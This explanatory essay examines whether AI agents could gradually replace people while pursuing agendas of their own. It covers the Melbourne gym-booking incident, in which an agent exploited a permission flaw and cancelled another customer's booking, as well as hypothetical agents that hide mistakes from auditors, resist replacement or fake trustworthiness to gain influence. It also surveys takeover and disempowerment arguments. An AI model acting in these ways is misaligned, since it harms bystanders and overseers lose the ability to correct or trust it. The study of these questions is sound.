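# Could AI systems gradually replace people by pursuing agendas of their own?

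## The scenario and the five things it requires

A "Westworld-style" takeover is an informal name for a worry about AI agents, meaning AI systems that take a series of actions toward a goal rather than only answering questions. In the scenario, firms, governments and private people keep giving agents more jobs because the agents do them well. Over time, the agents also use their positions to pursue aims that nobody gave them, and when people finally object, they can no longer take the positions back. The scenario combines the claim that AI takes over people's roles with the claim that AI pursues aims of its own. Either could be true without the other, but it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for both.

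The name comes from Michael Crichton's 1973 film and the HBO series that Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy based on it (2016–2022). In the film, guests at an amusement park fight and sleep with androids that play cowboys, knights and Romans, until the androids malfunction and start killing the guests. The androids of the series, called hosts, play scripted parts in a Wild West park. Staff wipe their memories after each run of the story, and their programming prevents them from harming anyone. One of their makers adds code that lets them become sentient over the decades. Some hosts recover their memories, and one of them, Dolores, leads a massacre and escapes into the outside world. There she brings down Rehoboam, an AI system that has been steering human lives. In the last season, a copy of Dolores who has taken over a company executive's body and identity replaces senior American officials with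 host copies and spreads an infection that makes people obey her. About two decades later, people in the cities act out storylines that the hosts' system writes for them. The series ends with humans and hosts close to wiping each other out.

Writers on AI used the series as a loose comparison almost as soon as it aired. In *Westworld Op-Ed*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on AI risks, Conn (2016) pointed out ordinary safety failures in the plot, such as one man being able to update the park's software with nobody checking it, and a single line of code being all that protects the guests from the hosts. In *No 'Westworld' Can Contain the Real Rise of AI*, Hsu (2017) thought the park itself was misleading, because the show's machines start out behind a fence, whereas real AI had already spread through the economy in products that millions of people used, without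 being sentient or rebelling. The gradual version of the worry starts from Hsu's picture, in which there is no breakout because people chose to use the machines.

The scenario does not require AI to be conscious. Conn asked Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, whether a robot could feel pain. Riedl answered by describing reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from a reward or penalty after each action. He compared the penalty to losing points in a computer game and did not think it would hurt. But he added that a machine that kept its memories could in theory learn to plan ahead to avoid penalties, and that its plans might include acting against people before they could harm it. In 2016, he thought robots capable of this were still a long way off. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Conn also interviewed, found it obvious that the hosts, as the show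 presents them, are conscious. The dangerous behaviour in Riedl's example would be the same whether or not the machine had feelings.

The scenario doesn't require human-looking bodies. Managers, loan officers and civil servants work mostly by sending messages, altering records and making payments, and software with the right accounts can do the same.

### Agents, roles and agendas

The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) makes the usual distinction between an AI assistant, which typically responds to requests, and an AI agent, which can use tools or software independently and take a series of actions toward a goal the user has set. The tools might be a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or a bank account. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its task. A role is a position with tasks and decisions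 attached, such as cashier, manager, official or companion. The decisions matter more than the tasks here, because software that decides who gets a permit has much more influence than software that types up permits, even if a single clerk used to do both.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its operators or developers intend. This covers both a program that finds a trick for passing a test and a machine that works against its makers for years. The Westworld scenario requires something narrower, an AI system with an agenda of its own, meaning aims that no operator or user set or would endorse and that the system pursues across tasks or over time. A single bad act is not enough, because the aims have to persist. Observers have to infer such aims from behaviour, so the definition doesn't cover what, if anything, the system experiences.

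### The Pilates booking

A small case from Melbourne shows why the narrower notion is useful. Andrew Bird, who works on AI for an Australian firm, was using OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model work as an agent. The Indian Express identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude. He wanted it to book gym classes that tended to fill quickly (Pilates, according to OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*). The agent found that the gym's booking software did not properly check users' permissions, and it reserved classes long before booking was supposed to open. Later, when Bird was fourth on a waiting list, he asked whether he could move up. The agent tried cancelling the entry of the person in first place and succeeded. It told Bird, "So, you've moved from #4 to #3 already," in a message reprinted in Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. Bird told it to put the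 other customer back, but it could not.

Bird had not asked for anyone's removal, but nothing in the episode points to an aim beyond the one he supplied. Both the early bookings and the cancellation served his request for a place in the class. The cancellation was a means to an assigned goal, an unwanted step an agent takes to complete its task. Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), discussed the case under the heading of goal misalignment and used the more exact term "specification gaming", which means finding a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

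One way to tell whether an agent acted to complete its task or to pursue an agenda of its own is to see what it does when the task changes. According to Information Age, Bird later used his agent to write to the software provider and warn it about the flaw. An agent trying to keep its access to the booking system would have had a reason to refuse or to write a useless email. This is weak evidence, because Bird was not running an experiment, but it helps distinguish the two explanations, which the cancellation alone could not do.

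The facts rest mostly on Bird's account, and Information Age reports considerable public scepticism about it because his employer sells AI products to other businesses. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told the magazine that nobody had specified the exact model, and that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually refuse to do this sort of thing. So the case is a poor guide to how often agents behave this way, but it adequately illustrates the distinction, which would hold even if Bird had embellished.

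News reports tend to blur that distinction with the word "rogue". In PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, an agent may "go rogue" merely by taking actions that its original instructions did not spell out, which Bird's agent did. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, resisted the label when he spoke to the Turkish news agency Anadolu. He said such agents successfully pursue the objective they have, in a way their operator did not intend, and he did not think that machines slipping out of human control altogether had "come to pass". He also suspects AI companies of publicising such incidents to advertise their products. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told Anadolu that there were by now too many incidents to dismiss as publicity. But he compared the agents to the genie of folklore, who grants someone else's wish in a way the wisher did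 not want, so the two men disagree about how alarming the incidents are but not about whose goal the agents were serving. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) likewise observes that in dozens of AI breaches, humans defined the objective and the agents improvised the means.

Unwanted means can still do harm. A stranger lost a place in a queue, and Schneier's other example, an agent that hacks an airline's database to get its user onto a full flight, would be worse. The boundary between unwanted means and an agenda of the agent's own is fairly clear for a task as short as booking a class, but it blurs as assignments get longer. Suppose a firm tells an agent to maximise the firm's profits, with no end date, and the agent starts hiding its mistakes from auditors and making itself hard to replace, because a replacement would interrupt the work. Each step is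 a means to the assigned goal, yet the agent now spends years pursuing an aim, keeping its position, that the firm never set and would not endorse. By the definition above, this counts as an agenda of its own, even though it grew out of an ordinary instruction.

### Five conditions

The full scenario requires five things to be true:

- Role-taking: AI systems hold positions that people used to hold, including positions with real decisions attached, and they do so across many important institutions.
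- Long independent action: the systems work for long stretches, through many steps, without a person checking or rescuing them.
- An agenda of its own: the systems pursue lasting aims that no operator or user set or would endorse.
- Entrenchment: removing the systems from their roles has become too costly or too difficult to do.
- Self-sufficiency: AI systems and machinery could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died.

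Role-taking, long independent action, an agenda and entrenchment are together enough for a lasting loss of control, provided that they hold widely. Removing them one at a time shows why. An AI system with an agenda but no role has to gain influence from outside, by hacking or persuasion. If a person reviews its work every hour, it has little room to pursue anything the reviewer would object to. Without an agenda, the systems keep doing what their operators ask, and any harm comes from human instructions. Without entrenchment, an operator who notices trouble can switch the system off and hire a person instead. When all five conditions hold, the systems that make the decisions are working toward ends nobody chose, and nobody can stop them. People might still be alive, and even comfortable, under such an arrangement.

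Entrenchment requires the least science fiction of the five, though it sounds the most like it. The machines do not have to resist being switched off. A company that has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work by hand may be unable to switch its software off for more than a day, even if the software follows every instruction. Crichton's film contains a version of this problem. He later complained that people remembered the killer robot but overlooked the scene in which the staff discuss whether to shut the resort down. As he told it, the staff did not really believe that anything would happen. When the supervisors cut the power, they trap themselves in their control room while the androids keep running on reserve power. Entrenchment is different from an irreversible act. Bird's agent could not restore the customer it had removed, but in every account of the case Bird could still stop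 using the agent.

Self-sufficiency matters for a separate question, whether AI systems could do without people altogether. Computers need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and human workers supply all of these. AI systems that took control while still depending on those workers would have to keep them alive and working, since almost any aim would fail once the power went out. The last season of the series mostly shows this kind of control, with a human population that obeys. AI systems could survive human extinction only if they were self-sufficient, which depends more on factories and robots than on office work.

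The same systems have to meet all the conditions at the same time. If a laboratory found a persistent agenda in an experimental model, while a tax office could no longer function without a different, docile program, two conditions would have been met but the scenario would be no closer. The conditions also affect one another. Agents that can work longer alone will get more roles, and a system that has held a role for years is harder to remove. If the four conditions that suffice for loss of control were independent, and each had an even chance of being met, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Because they are linked, the true figure could be well above that, and nobody has a reliable way of calculating it.

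### Three stories

Once the conditions are separate, so are three stories that often pass for one.

AI systems could also replace people without having agendas of their own. People would hand over roles because the systems are cheaper or better, and the systems would do what people instruct them to do. People would lose their wages first, then their skills, and eventually their say in how things run. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It requires role-taking and, for the loss to last, entrenchment.

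An AI system could instead pursue aims of its own without gradually replacing people. The system, perhaps one still in testing, might steal access, deceive its overseers or sabotage work, and it could do great damage in a week while people still held their jobs and offices.

The Westworld story combines AI replacing people with AI pursuing its own agenda, and each makes the other worse. An agent can do more to pursue its agenda if it already holds a role that people used to fill. If it approves payments, for example, it doesn't need to break into the bank. The agenda also gives the agent a reason to keep its role when people want it back. But fixing one problem would not necessarily fix the other. Making AI perfectly obedient would not prevent replacement, and a law reserving jobs for people would not stop a misaligned system from escaping a laboratory.

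Each piece of evidence therefore bears on only some of the conditions. Figures on hiring and dismissals can establish that AI systems are taking over people's roles, but not that the systems have aims of their own, since a company that replaces its staff with software is pursuing the company's aims. Tests of how long agents can work unaided are evidence about independent action, but not about what the agents are aiming for. A break-in by an agent may be evidence of an agenda if the agent was after something beyond its task. Otherwise it is like the Pilates booking, where a few steps were taken without Bird's approval, but he had delegated the chore and the goal was his throughout.

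## The argument that people lose their place even if no AI wants it

Six researchers, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, have given the fullest account of how AI could displace people without having aims of its own. Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, posted the first version in January, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, brought a revised one to ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in July. They think people could lose their influence even if AI improves slowly and no system seeks power or conspires with others. Their case consists of six claims:

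1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and buying, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over the labour and the thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
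4. Where institutions already profit from harming people, AI will help them do it more efficiently.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a loss of influence in one spreads to the others.
6. If all of them drift together, people end up permanently unable to command resources or affect outcomes. The authors count this as an existential catastrophe, and they think it could end in extinction.

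This is reasoning about incentives, without an experiment behind it, so it has to stand or fall by its individual steps.

### Deliberate control and being needed

People use explicit control when they deliberately steer an institution, as when voters dismiss a government or customers stop buying a product. Implicit control exists because institutions need people. A government that plans something its citizens hate still needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers to go along with it, and the plan will fail if enough of them refuse. Nobody has to organise this kind of control for it to work, and officials often take the possibility of refusal into account in advance.

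Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control matters more than it seems, because no modern society has been without it. Explicit control also depends on it. Most people buy things with wages, which they receive because an employer needs their work. An election result binds a government because officials, police and soldiers act on it. If machines did all these jobs, people could still vote, but the government would have less reason to honour the result.

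Duvenaud put the point more bluntly to the interviewer Wilbin. He said Western states have treated people well for the last two or three hundred years because they needed them, and "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argued that countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies, and that competition did more for democracy than moral enlightenment did. Pensioners are a difficult case for this view, because rich democracies mostly treat them well even though they no longer work. But pensioners vote, and today's workers expect to grow old themselves, so this good treatment might not survive in a society where hardly anyone worked.

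Countries that live on oil offer a closer comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use, compares a state funded by AI profits to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments earn most of their income from oil and therefore depend less on their citizens' work. The paper claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi and Omani citizens. Their governments spend heavily on public jobs and subsidies while giving them little say in politics, which suggests that a government that doesn't need its people's labour can still keep them comfortable, but that this comfort doesn't give them influence. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions built while a government needed its people's work may survive when it needs that work less. This supports the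 paper's main recommendation, which is to pass the tax before governments lose their incentive to do so.

### Why firms would hand over the work

According to the economic part of the argument, several pressures would lead firms to replace people even if their managers disliked the result. One is competition. Suppose two freight companies use AI to plan routes and set prices, and one of them makes a manager approve every change. If the AI's decisions are good, the approvals only cause delays, and the cautious company loses contracts to its rival. Its managers may understand the long-term danger, but going bankrupt would not remove it. Because the pressure applies to decisions as much as to routine tasks, Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand over authority along with the work. This assumes that the AI has good judgement. If it makes expensive mistakes, competition will favour the company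 that requires a manager's approval.

AI systems are also easier to scale than a human workforce, which adds to the pressure to replace people. A company that needs a thousand more accountants has to find people who have spent years in training. Once an AI system can do the job, the company can run a thousand copies at any hour for the price of the computing, and one update improves them all. AI could therefore take over an occupation much faster than the people in it could learn another.

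Governance gaps arise because lawmakers work more slowly than firms. By the time a regulator has studied how banks use AI to approve loans, the banks may have switched to a newer system and dismissed their loan officers. If the regulator then required human review, the banks would no longer have the staff to do it.

The last mechanism, anticipatory disinvestment, starts before AI can do the job. The benefits of training take years to arrive, so people decide whether to train by guessing what the future will be like. A hospital that expects AI to read its scans in ten years has less reason to train radiologists now, and a student has less reason to become one. Ten years later radiologists are scarce, and the hospital needs the AI even if it has turned out worse than everyone expected. This mechanism leads most directly from replacement to entrenchment, because the people who could have taken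 the role back never learned to do it.

This could happen without a sudden switch from human workers to independent agents. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and assistants. Such teams might be more efficient but produce work that reflects systematically different values from those of people working without AI. Important work could then drift away from human values while a person was still nominally doing it.

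### Relative and absolute loss

Relative disempowerment means people lose influence over the economy compared with AI, though they may be no poorer and may even grow richer. Absolute disempowerment means people can no longer secure what they need to live. The labour share, the part of all income that workers receive as wages, helps explain the difference. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Output | Labour share | Wages | All other income |
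|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Relative loss | 300 | 20% | 60 | 240 |
| Absolute loss | 500 | 5% | 25 | 475 |

If output starts at 100 and workers earn 60 of it, they still earn 60 when output triples and the labour share falls to 20 per cent. They can buy as much as before, provided prices stay the same. But their share of income has fallen by two thirds, so producers have much less reason to care what they want. If output reaches 500 and the labour share drops to 5 per cent, workers earn 25, less than half of what they used to, unless income from capital or government transfers makes up the difference.

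Workers are short by 35, which a tax of about 7 per cent on the other 475 of income would cover. Restoring their share to 60 per cent of all income would take 275, or a tax of about 58 per cent. A society this rich could therefore easily afford to keep workers from becoming poorer in absolute terms. The difficulty would be getting a government to do so once it no longer relied on workers.

The main objection to the whole argument is that a falling labour share takes nothing away from humanity collectively if the other 475 in the example goes to human shareholders. It only moves income from workers to owners.

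### How culture and the state would follow

Until recently, people had to make culture as well as consume it. They also had to stay alive and productive for their ideas to last, so a belief that led its followers to stop working or eating tended to vanish with them. If AI writes most of the songs, news and arguments, and the economy no longer needs human work, an idea could ruin the people who hold it and still spread just as fast. AI companions could also replace some of the friends and relatives people get their views from.

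The state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight. A government that taxes AI profits and uses AI for paperwork and policing needs them less. Elections could continue and ministers could still sign laws, while AI systems drafted the laws, explained them to ministers and applied them to the public. Revolt, the last resort of people whose government ignores them, would also become harder if AI replaced the soldiers and police who might refuse to shoot.

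People normally use one of these systems to repair another, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that to stop working. Suppose workers who have lost their wages ask parliament to tax the AI companies. The companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and on content that makes the tax unpopular. Parliament gets much of its revenue from the same companies and fears they will move abroad. The workers can't strike, as they could have in the past, because they no longer have jobs.

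Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI and wrote a long critique of the argument in 2025, asked why the influence shouldn't run the other way. The economy, culture and the state start out more or less on people's side, he argued, so each could help keep the others there. One of its authors replied that they could just as easily pull each other down. The connections between the systems don't determine which will happen. That depends on which pressures are stronger, and the argument doesn't measure them.

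### If people still own everything

Davidson's main objection is that people would, by default, still own the capital. If AI systems did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to those owners. They could have AI invest their money for them, just as some people today use professional investors. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. Davidson agrees that most people might fare badly under these conditions, but he thinks the likely result is a small group of extremely powerful humans rather than everyone losing control.

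Kulveit answered that property and taxation are only as reliable as the state that enforces them. Davidson replied that property already depends completely on the state, so he didn't see what would change. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that the change would be the loss of wages. Someone who loses their savings today can still go to work, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve, and in a world without wages everybody is in the pensioner's position. This is a good answer for ordinary savers but a weaker one for the richest owners, who would probably have considerable influence over the state that protects their property.

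The same co-author observed in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so people who own a share of the economy might not own any of the part that grows. Davidson and another participant answered that the same barriers would apply to AI systems. If so, the barriers help explain how wealth could become concentrated among a few people, but not how people as a whole would lose it.

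Kulveit also doubts that income collected in someone's name is really theirs to use. The British tax authority still works for His Majesty, as its predecessors did centuries ago, but the king no longer sets the taxes or decides how the money is spent. Owners of AI companies might similarly lose control of income collected in their name. Another reader objected that the way European kings lost power sounds more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, since Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II was deposed. The reader allowed that persuasion also played a part, since the French court read Voltaire and some aristocrats came to agree with their critics.

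Ownership may also not be enough to keep people in control of culture. Davidson expects people to keep that control as long as they have the money, because AI companies will have to make what people want to watch and read. Kulveit thinks this reverses cause and effect, since culture largely determines what people want. He gave the example of people in India and Pakistan who have hardly any money but influence political argument in the United States through anonymous accounts. Davidson found the example interesting but noted that the AI systems, unlike those account holders, would have human owners.

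### Aligned with whom?

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument either need misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. Kulveit disagrees, but they mean different things by alignment. Kulveit calls a system aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of. A company's AI could serve the company faithfully, and a ministry's AI could serve the ministry, while both institutions gradually stopped serving the public. He concedes that the argument would not hold for AI that carried out what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection. An AI system can fall well short of that far more demanding standard without having an agenda of its own.

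Government is the hardest case for Davidson's view. Kulveit argues that if a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, the humans in office will end up approving whatever the systems put in front of them. If the systems serve the president personally, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which he expects both officials and citizens to fight. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. These are reasonable questions, and an answer would need to describe particular officials who understood the problem but still failed to fix it. Davidson complained that the paper never gets that concrete.

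Davidson also denied that handing decisions to AI has to be a loss. He argued that people are often selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent, and that if aligned AI decided better, refusing its help could be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. By that definition, a city that lets AI run its power grid has only delegated a job, as long as it can still change the instructions or replace the system. Davidson's argument is a good reason to delegate a great deal to AI, but it doesn't justify doing so irrevocably.

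Even with that test, it is hard to say how much influence people have now. One reader of the paper pointed out that a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably get a particular data centre switched off today, because laws and procedures protect its owner. Another thought that a large enough majority could do it by changing the law, if people cared strongly. A claim that AI is reducing human control needs a baseline for how much control people have now, and the paper's is vague.

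### Whether people would notice in time

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is less urgent than a sudden seizure of power because it would be slow enough for people to watch it unfold, understand it better than anyone can now, and use AI to help them respond. He also could not see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI laboratories would all lose power if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. These leaders would have strong reasons to act, there are few of them, and they would have many chances to bargain with one another.

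One author answered that leaders might knowingly accept the loss. A ruler or company head might settle for a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI would take over their domain and do as it pleased. Each such deal would put pressure on rivals to make one too, because anyone who refused might not last long enough for their caution to matter. Cooperation could also break down over how to divide the gains. Davidson thought this story assumed misalignment without saying so, since the leaders could have handed their domains to AI that represented their interests. The author disagreed, saying that people would be giving up long-term control for short-term advantage, and that more powerful technology makes this trade more dangerous.

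Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for years, which he thinks the most distinctive version of the argument requires. He expects people to put millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were reasonably well aligned, they would make progress and the next ones would be better. If they deliberately sabotaged the work, the danger would come from influence-seeking AI, which needs a separate argument. He admits that slight misalignment might last, for example if even willing systems found it too hard to work out what people would want in very complicated situations.

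Davidson then tried to build the best version of the scenario. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. People who let their AI systems pursue worthless projects some of the time gain an advantage over people who refuse, and they adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. They come to dislike AI that tells them the truth about this, so companies stop offering it. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that divert more than 99 per cent of the value to their own ends. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely on such a scale. But by this stage the AI systems plainly have aims of their own, even if they never seek power, so the scenario is no longer one in which no AI wants anything.

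Davidson guessed that a future in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is one person's estimate, from notes he called very rough, and other readers disagreed widely. One put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy at around 40 per cent. That figure is not directly comparable with Davidson's because it includes extreme concentration of power, which he considers more likely.

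A different reader listed three properties of the world that would make complete disempowerment unlikely:

- Developers can keep AI systems from lying outrageously or tampering with measurements.
- No powerful society gives AI systems strong property rights before it is confident that they share human values.
- There is no war so intense that destroying humanity seems like an acceptable risk.

If these three properties hold, shareholders can see what their AI systems are doing and redirect them, politicians can change a policy that has terrible results, and consumers can choose what they watch. The reader was not certain that the properties hold, and thought there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that AI able to replace humans would be scheming against them. The reader also granted that if the world lost any of the three, the feedback between the economy, culture and the state would make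 it hard to recover.

One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of them fully breaking down. A lot of harm comes from businesses that pursue profit ruthlessly without telling outright lies. A chief executive can stop a harmful practice in one firm, but competitors carry on with it. The author agreed that the law would probably not grant AI systems property rights soon, but expected them to gain decision-making power in practice. Investors already have little idea what the companies they own are doing.

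The reader's answer to this last point is hard to rebut. Shareholders who know little about their companies still collect the profits and can spend them as they like. The reader asked for a simple story, even a caricature, in which each step is plausible and power ends up with neither shareholders nor dictators nor corrupt politicians. Until someone supplies one, the argument that most people will lose their place is considerably stronger than the argument that everyone will.

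### The missing conflict

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a different objection to the scenario. He agrees that the economy, culture and politics should be considered together, but objects that the scenario's feedback loops only ever make things worse. In his view, it leaves out negative feedback, in which a harmful change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it. As a result, people in the scenario mostly watch while they lose their place.

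Jedlička has plenty of historical examples of people who resisted new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects resistance to grow, partly because AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who are better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their independence to it. Attachment to AI companions could strengthen the loyalists, while resentment of systems that tell people what to do could strengthen the radicals.

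He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strict AI laws and strong social protection, China's Communist Party controls both companies and public debate, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary rules. These differences make it less likely that people would lose their place worldwide, but they may not prevent it if countries that keep people in their roles fall behind countries that don't. How well they protect people depends on how large an advantage AI gives and on whether governments can agree to limit the competition.

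Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very powerful AI become strong enough to redirect its development. "Singularity" usually means the technological breakthrough, but in his account the social upheaval can come before it. The prediction that AI will displace people could then help prevent that displacement, because people who believe the prediction have a reason to organise.

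This objection gives good reason to doubt that the scenario would unfold smoothly, but less reason to doubt where it ends. Jedlička describes the direct effect of the machine-breaking as often short-lived, and he allows that unrest could strengthen the existing order if governments suppress it. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before conflict interrupts them. Some of the resistance he describes also depends on the implicit control that AI is supposed to remove. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, as the studios needed screenwriters in 2023. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as well, the same strike would put much less pressure on the studios. Conflict is therefore most likely to change the outcome while people still do much of the work, which is a reason to doubt Davidson's advice to deal with the problem as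 it appears.

### Whether peaceful displacement would be bad

In a comment on Kulveit's post, Matthew Barnett questions whether people should want to prevent this outcome. The aristocracy lost much of its power because of the industrial revolution, and few people regard that as a tragedy. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become poorer, because the economy was growing, and most other people became better off. Barnett thinks humans could similarly lose influence to AI systems and still live well by trading with them. He adds that AI systems may matter morally in their own right, in which case a future that belongs partly to them might be desirable. He objects to AI taking power by force, but much less to a transfer through law and voluntary exchange.

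Other readers asked what people would have to trade if machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property. Retired people live on savings, investments and public support without selling labour, and the law protects them from a society that could easily overpower them. His critics doubted that the law would bind systems much more capable than the people it protected. They also pointed out that if AI systems earned higher returns on their capital than people did, the systems would eventually own nearly all capital.

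The aristocracy is also a less comforting precedent than Barnett suggests. Aristocrats who lost their privileges still lived among people with the same bodily needs, in an economy that had to feed and house everyone, whereas AI systems need electricity and chips. One critic asked about a case in which AI systems legally bought up farmland for other uses and left many people unable to provide for themselves. Barnett agreed that mass destitution would be bad, whoever caused it, but he thought it unlikely because automation would create so much wealth that supporting every human would be easy. In the illustration above, that support would require a tax of about 7 per cent. Whether people received the money would still depend on states that no longer needed them.

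## The argument that influence-seeking AI systems would spread through institutions

Davidson set influence-seeking AI aside because it needs a separate argument. An AI system is influence-seeking if it tends to gain or keep resources, access or position, whatever its final aim. The argument that such systems would spread is older than the one about gradual disempowerment. It is meant to explain how an AI system could develop aims that nobody gave it, and why people would then give it more and more jobs.

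### Good behaviour as a strategy

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, starts from how developers train AI. Training tries out a huge number of policies (ways of deciding what to do) and keeps refining the ones that score well. The score doesn't distinguish a policy that aims to do the task from one that aims for influence, because the second will also perform well if it understands that developers don't deploy systems that perform badly.

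Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. It might produce many, because influence helps with a wide variety of goals, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. On the other hand, training makes small changes to policies that already succeed. A model might do roughly what its developers want before it is clever enough to fake good behaviour, and at that stage seeking influence wouldn't improve its score. If it later became clever enough while still slightly misunderstanding the goal, seeking influence a bit more could raise its score as much as understanding the goal better. Christiano found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

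Counting possible goals is weak evidence, however. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) repeats a comparison he heard from Ben Garfinkel. Hardly any arrangement of car parts makes a working car, but that is no evidence that a car that engineers built on purpose won't work. The important question is how precisely developers can shape an AI system's goals, and Carlsmith regards it as empirical and still open.

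In Christiano's story, influence-seeking systems gain roles by being useful. They make money for their owners, give sensible advice so that people will consult them again, and look as harmless as possible. If overseers respond by favouring systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain influence. Once the systems can outthink their overseers, people need AI to check them, and the AI that does this is produced by the same kind of training.

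People would notice some of this behavior. An automated company might take the money and disappear, or a policing system might resist being shut down after someone caught it misbehaving. But Christiano worries that if people fix the small failures quickly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for an expensive solution. They would find out how bad the problem was during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, when some systems fail, the failures spread, and influence-seekers no longer have a reason to behave. He also describes a quieter ending, in which generals give an order and nobody carries it out.

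Some readers took "influence" to mean persuasion. Carl Shulman commented on the post that Christiano's wording encouraged this mistake. He argued that by the time AI systems had gained enough influence, any effective army would consist of robots, so the systems would also control the weapons.

### Companies that trade with each other

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which AI replaces workers without any system having to deceive anyone. Technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms, and the managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate faster than people can, so they increasingly deal with each other, in materials, property, construction and utilities, and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually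 these firms, which Critch calls the production web, need nothing from other companies. Within a few more years, most of them have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

Each company pursues whatever goal its software learned when engineers tuned it for good business results. That goal is roughly to maximise production in the company's industry, but nobody can determine it exactly from the software's parameters. People are slow to notice a problem because they are getting richer. Goods are so cheap that courts, which ask whether consumers are worse off, find no harm. The companies switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend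 on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

Critch gives several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, banks automate to keep up with the companies. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever takes the next step in automating. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. He concludes that fixing or shutting down a particular AI system wouldn't be enough without also reducing the competitive pressure.

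Competition explains why the companies automate, but not why they stop serving their owners. Davidson's point about ownership applies here too, since a fully automated company could still pay its profits to human shareholders. Critch's ending therefore depends on the unreadable objectives. Without them, his story is about AI replacing people without pursuing an agenda of its own. To explain why an owner might accept such software, he quotes the research group AI Impacts: "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future." Bob's slightly misaligned AI makes him rich, and most of the harm falls on other people.

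### Systems that are hard to remove

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks makes an explicitly Darwinian argument. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks web browsers meet all three. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft's newer browser uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. AI agents also differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and customers adopt the ones that work best.

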